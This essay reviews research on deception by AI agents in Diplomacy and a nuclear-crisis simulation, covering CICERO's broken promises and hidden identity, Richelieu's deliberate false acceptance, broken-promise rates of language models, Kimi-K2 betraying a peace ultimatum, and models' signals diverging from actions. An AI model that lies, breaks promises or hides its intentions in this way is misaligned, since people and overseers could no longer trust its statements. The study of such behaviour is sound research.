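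*AI Deception* treats CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend much like the broken promises, saying in its appendix that CICERO's goal in giving the excuse was to win by building trust. The excuse may well have made CICERO seem more human, but CICERO's planning dealt only with orders and so could not have chosen the excuse for that purpose. The message model had learned from people, who do give such excuses when they leave an online game for ten minutes. The developers had written rules to remove messages about CICERO's personal life, but this one got through.

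### From the current plan to honesty

CICERO's developers argue that it is honest because it writes each message from its current plan, so its messages state what it intends to do. But the messages did not always state its intentions, since the message model could depart from the plan, and much of what it wrote was about matters for which CICERO had no plan. Even when a message does state what CICERO currently intends, whether that makes it honest depends on what counts as deception.

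The appendix to *AI Deception* cites two philosophical definitions of lying. On the traditional definition, a liar says something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen drops the intention and defines lying as "asserting what one does not believe". Applying either definition to CICERO requires deciding what counts as a belief. When CICERO makes statements about its own moves, the closest thing it has to a belief is its planned action. The paper's own definition of deception doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. A system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth.

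| Mismatch | Traditional lie | Lie in Sorensen's sense | Deception in *AI Deception*'s sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Doubtful, since planning did not choose the falsehood | Yes | Yes, if such reports regularly help CICERO |
| Revised plan | No | No | Yes, if CICERO regularly gains from the outdated belief |
| Unmentioned attack | No | No | Yes, if the silence regularly misleads victims |
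| Unplanned promise | Doubtful | Yes, since CICERO has no such plan | Yes, if such promises regularly help CICERO |
| Invented fact | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear from one case |

The developers have a good case under the traditional definition, because no part of CICERO is known to choose a statement in order to make someone believe a falsehood. Sorensen's definition gives a different result, because a promise of peace for several years is an assertion with no plan behind it. Writing messages from the current plan does not prevent such promises.

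An attack that CICERO never mentioned is not a lie under either definition. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a study of deception between artificial agents, cites CICERO as a system that learns to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This is only partly right, because CICERO does forecast its opponents' orders, though it has no model of what they believe, and its silences come from imitating humans and filtering messages. *AI Deception* would still count these silences as deception if they regularly misled people to CICERO's advantage. It does so for language models that played killers in a text game and expressed sadness about their victims. Their remarks were not false, but they made other players less likely to identify the killer.

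How deception is defined matters most for CICERO when it revises a plan. In *AI Deception*, "systematic" means that the false beliefs are regularly connected with an outcome the system promotes. CICERO's broken promises fit this description fairly well, since it tends to break a promise when another action scores better, sometimes because the other player is still relying on the promise. CICERO can therefore regularly benefit from beliefs that its messages created, even if each message matched its plan when sent.

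One objection is that this would make anyone who changes plans for good reasons a deceiver. *We need to talk about Cicero* answers with an example about sharing a flat. Someone who agrees to move in and is then offered a job in another town has not lied. But he should tell his future flatmate at once. If he says nothing for weeks, he lets that person rely on something he knows is untrue. The essay concludes that CICERO lacked this concern for when and how to change plans. CICERO's design supports that conclusion, since a change of plan did not prompt it to send a message.

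*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a separate survey from 2025, bases its definition on signalling theory from research on animal deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues define deception by its purpose, as speech meant to alter a belief, but they detect it by comparing messages with moves. They found that CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, which gives little support to the label "expert liar". Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

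The claim that CICERO *learned* to deceive also needs qualifying. *AI Deception* discusses CICERO among systems trained with reinforcement learning to win games, and argues that training in competitive games selects for deception. But CICERO's self-play contained no conversation, so it could not reward a misleading message. The message model may have picked up the wording of lies from people, and the planner may have chosen moves that broke promises because they scored better, but neither learned from experience that lying to an ally helps win the game. Studying a collaborative game instead, as the paper suggests Meta should have done, would have removed much of the incentive to break promises, but also the problem the team had set out to solve, which was how to build trust among players who have reason to distrust one another.

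The most widespread false belief in the league was that all seven players were human. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they withheld CICERO's identity partly to see how well it could pass as a person, and they told the players about it after the experiments. CICERO would have benefited from this concealment even if it had kept every promise.

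## Diplomacy players that use one general language model

CICERO has one part that chooses orders and another that writes messages, and the intent connects them. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who helped develop CICERO, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the team had good strategic reasons for aligning CICERO's messages with its plans. Several later agents use a single general language model for both jobs and have no policy trained on human Diplomacy moves to serve as an anchor. Human habits still influence their play because the language model learned from a great deal of human writing, but no formula penalises them for departing from those habits.

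### Richelieu and the false acceptance

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that prompts a language model, such as GPT-4, several times each turn. The model first infers what the other powers want and which are allies or enemies. It then sets a sub-goal, such as weakening Russia, and revises it using similar positions from earlier games. After negotiating, it chooses orders that fit the sub-goal and what it learned from the conversations.

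Between turns, Richelieu stores the board, its sub-goal, the messages and everyone's orders, along with a score for how well the sub-goal worked. It builds this memory by playing all seven powers against one another. It also keeps a credibility score for each other player, based on whether their statements proved true.

Guan and colleagues describe no similar check on Richelieu's own messages. A sub-goal is also much less specific than CICERO's intent, since many sets of orders could weaken Russia. Richelieu's background instructions allow it to deceive others to achieve its goals, and before it writes a message, it reasons about whether it needs to deceive the other player.

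In one published game, Richelieu does this as Germany. England proposed a ceasefire in Holland and Belgium and a joint attack on France, in which German units would support England into Brest. Richelieu suspected that England would attack Belgium or Berlin once the German units were busy elsewhere. It pretended to accept the offer, but also told France that it was willing to stop fighting so that France could concentrate on England. It then kept its forces in Belgium. England attacked Belgium from Holland and failed.

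Here the private plan, the message and the order are all known, and the message contradicts the plan. In CICERO, the same acceptance would probably have been a writing error that got past the filters. Richelieu's acceptance is closer to a lie in the traditional sense, because the program produced the false statement in order to mislead England. But Guan and colleagues selected this single game to show Richelieu avoiding a trap, so it doesn't show how often Richelieu lies.

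The study does not count lies or kept promises. Its nearest measure is Richelieu's accuracy in identifying relationships and other players' sub-goals. In games where every power used the Richelieu design, that accuracy was about 86% for relationships and about 74% for sub-goals.

Guan and colleagues also tested the parts of the design by adding them one at a time to three agents that played against four CICEROs. A loss means that a player lost all its centres or that someone else won outright. Adding sub-goals reduced the agents' losses from 87.5% to 65.3%, and adding the negotiation steps reduced them to 57.3%. Explicit planning therefore helped a general language model a great deal, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the parts. The test measures game results, so it doesn't show whether planning made Richelieu's messages more truthful.

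### Diaries and written intents

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler system, a harness that describes the game to a language model in text and passes the model's orders to the game engine. The harness works with ordinary chat models that have had no Diplomacy training, including ones with only 24 billion parameters.

For each power, the harness keeps a private diary, a list of goals and a label for every other player, from "Enemy" to "Ally". In each negotiation round, all the models write their messages at the same time. Each model then summarises what happened, updates its goals and labels, and writes its intent for the coming orders. This should include the moves it has agreed to and, in the prompt's words, "whether you intend to fulfil them".

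CICERO chooses its intent, a set of planned orders, before writing a message based on it. A model in the harness writes its intent after a round of messages, when it may already have made promises. That intent could influence the next round's messages, but no rule requires them to follow it.

To choose orders, the model receives the board, its diary, its goals and lists of legal orders, and it writes out its reasoning before its answer. According to the summary prompt, the model will not see the full negotiation when it chooses orders, so it could forget an agreement missing from the summary. However, the published template for order prompts has a space for the current messages, so the model may see some of them. The harness checks whether orders are legal, but Duffy and colleagues describe no check that the orders match the written intent or the messages.

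### How often the models broke promises

Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models kept their promises, using eight games for each model. The model under study always played France. One copy of GPT-4o read that model's messages and sorted its promises into four types. Another copy compared those promises with the next set of orders. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and the rates varied widely by type of promise.

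| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence, including non-aggression | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how their promises would limit them strategically, so they kept the easy ones and broke the most restrictive. But the models may also have found promises of support harder to carry out. The prompt lists the ways a model can support its own units, but instructs it to work out supports for other powers itself. In the team's wider tests, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" may have been failed attempts to help.

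Promises to stay out of a conflict or not to attack are much easier to keep, because a model can often keep them by doing nothing. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 differ most on these promises, but they break promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate. The mix of promises explains little of the overall gap, since Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini-2.5-Flash. The gap therefore probably reflects the models' choices more than their skill at writing orders.

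The judges add further uncertainty. The prompt for finding promises counts phrases such as "We should..." as implicit agreements, although a player who makes a suggestion hasn't necessarily promised anything. In a reliability check, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings labeled 50 messages and agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5, a moderate level. Because all three judges were the same model, they could make the same mistakes.

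### An ultimatum to Italy

The judges also look only at the next set of orders. In one published game, Kimi-K2 played France and a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played Italy. In fall 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. It offered Italy a choice between "peace with a secure Italian boot" and war.

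Duffy and colleagues report that Italy complied with the demands. In its diary for spring 1908, France wrote that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and proposed moving it to Rome with support from a fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea. France then invaded.

France's promise to move to Tuscany could count as kept in 1906, even though the move put a French army next to Rome. The invasion came three turns later, so a check of only the next orders would not connect it with the ultimatum. The measured rates can therefore miss betrayals of longer agreements. They can also count some honest failures as broken promises.

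The published diary entry, from the turn of the invasion, shows that the order followed a written plan, but not whether Kimi-K2 already intended to attack when it offered peace. The same question remains open for CICERO's disputed peace agreements. The harness requires a written intent every turn, so its logs could help answer the question for Kimi-K2, but Duffy and colleagues do not report how often intents and messages agreed.

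A separate experiment tested deliberate lies. The researchers created a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method, and ran 20 trials for each method. Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Success meant that another model changed its label for Turkey to something better than "Enemy", so the experiment measured how lies affected stated attitudes, not orders. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and a different model might be harder to persuade.

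### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

A simulation outside Diplomacy compares what models announce with what they do more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose both a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the instructions allowed the signal and the action to differ.

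Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, with rates of 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude's rate depended heavily on how far the conflict had escalated. Payne gives each option a number up to 1,000, which the models don't see, and groups Claude's results by level.

| Level of escalation | Action matched signal | Action milder than signal | Action more severe than signal |
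|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels, but usually went further than it had announced at higher ones. An average of about 70% is therefore a poor guide to how far a rival could trust a signal when the stakes were high.

The model chooses its signal and action in the same step, so it can't revise its plan between them. If the two don't match, the signal was a false report of the model's current plan. CICERO's published messages leave it unclear whether a mismatch is a false report or a revised plan. The signal and action also come from the same list of options, so no judge has to interpret a loosely worded promise.

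However, random accidents in the simulation could make an action more severe than the one the model had chosen. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear campaign (level 725) and chose it, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war (level 1,000). Payne lists this turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000. If the agreement rates also use actions after accidents, they slightly understate how often the models chose what they had signalled.

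The same game shows that a model can surprise its rival without a false signal. Payne (2026), summarising his study in *Shall we play a game?*, says that opponents never anticipated GPT-5.2's sudden escalations. On the turn when it surprised its rival, GPT-5.2's signal matched its choice, but the rival had to choose at the same time and expected further restraint. One turn earlier, GPT-5.2 had signalled 350 and acted at only 80, which gave its rival another reason to discount its threats.

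Diplomacy requires a different kind of agreement between words and actions than Payne's simulation does. Its players negotiate in free text, and an ally can change its orders in response before the turn ends. A false promise of support can ruin an ally's attack on that same turn. Payne's simulation has two rivals, no alliances and no joint moves, and the signal seems to reach the rival too late to affect its choice that turn. Signals mostly threaten or reassure, so a model loses less by departing from them than a Diplomacy player who needs an ally's help loses by breaking a promise. The simulation also gives the model separate boxes for the signal and the action, which may encourage it to treat them as different choices.

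### What a separate planner might add

These later agents show that a program can negotiate and play full games of Diplomacy without an anchor trained on human moves. A general language model has already learned English and many human conventions from its training text, so it doesn't need a dedicated set of Diplomacy games for this.

Writing down a plan doesn't ensure that a player keeps its promises. Models in Duffy and colleagues' harness wrote an intent every turn and still broke many promises, though the judges' errors make the exact share uncertain. Richelieu also had a plan and decided to hide it by giving a false acceptance. CICERO's rule that messages must start from its planned orders doesn't need a human anchor. Designers could apply it to a general language model by having the model settle its orders before it writes messages and by rejecting messages that contradict those orders.

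The available figures can't show how much such a rule would help. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured CICERO's broken commitments as a share of all its messages, whereas the harness figures are shares of promises, and the two studies used different detectors and opponents. CICERO and the later agents also differ in their language models, training and instructions, so even with the same measure, a difference in honesty could have causes other than the planner or the anchor.

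There is little direct evidence on whether Diplomacy agents' messages match their private plans. Li and colleagues note that many studies of language models in the game focus more on final results than on the negotiation. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how agents' language changes as they train on Diplomacy. One of its hypotheses is that they increasingly offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments. More explicit offers would be easier to check against the agents' orders, but the agents might still not keep them.

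In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues use a more suitable method in other repeated games. They record a model's private intent, public announcement and final action separately, so they can tell whether it had already planned to depart from its announcement. In Diplomacy, researchers could use the same method to compare two versions of one language model against the same opponents, requiring only one version to base its messages on orders it had already chosen. Adding a human anchor to both versions would then test whether the anchor has a separate effect.
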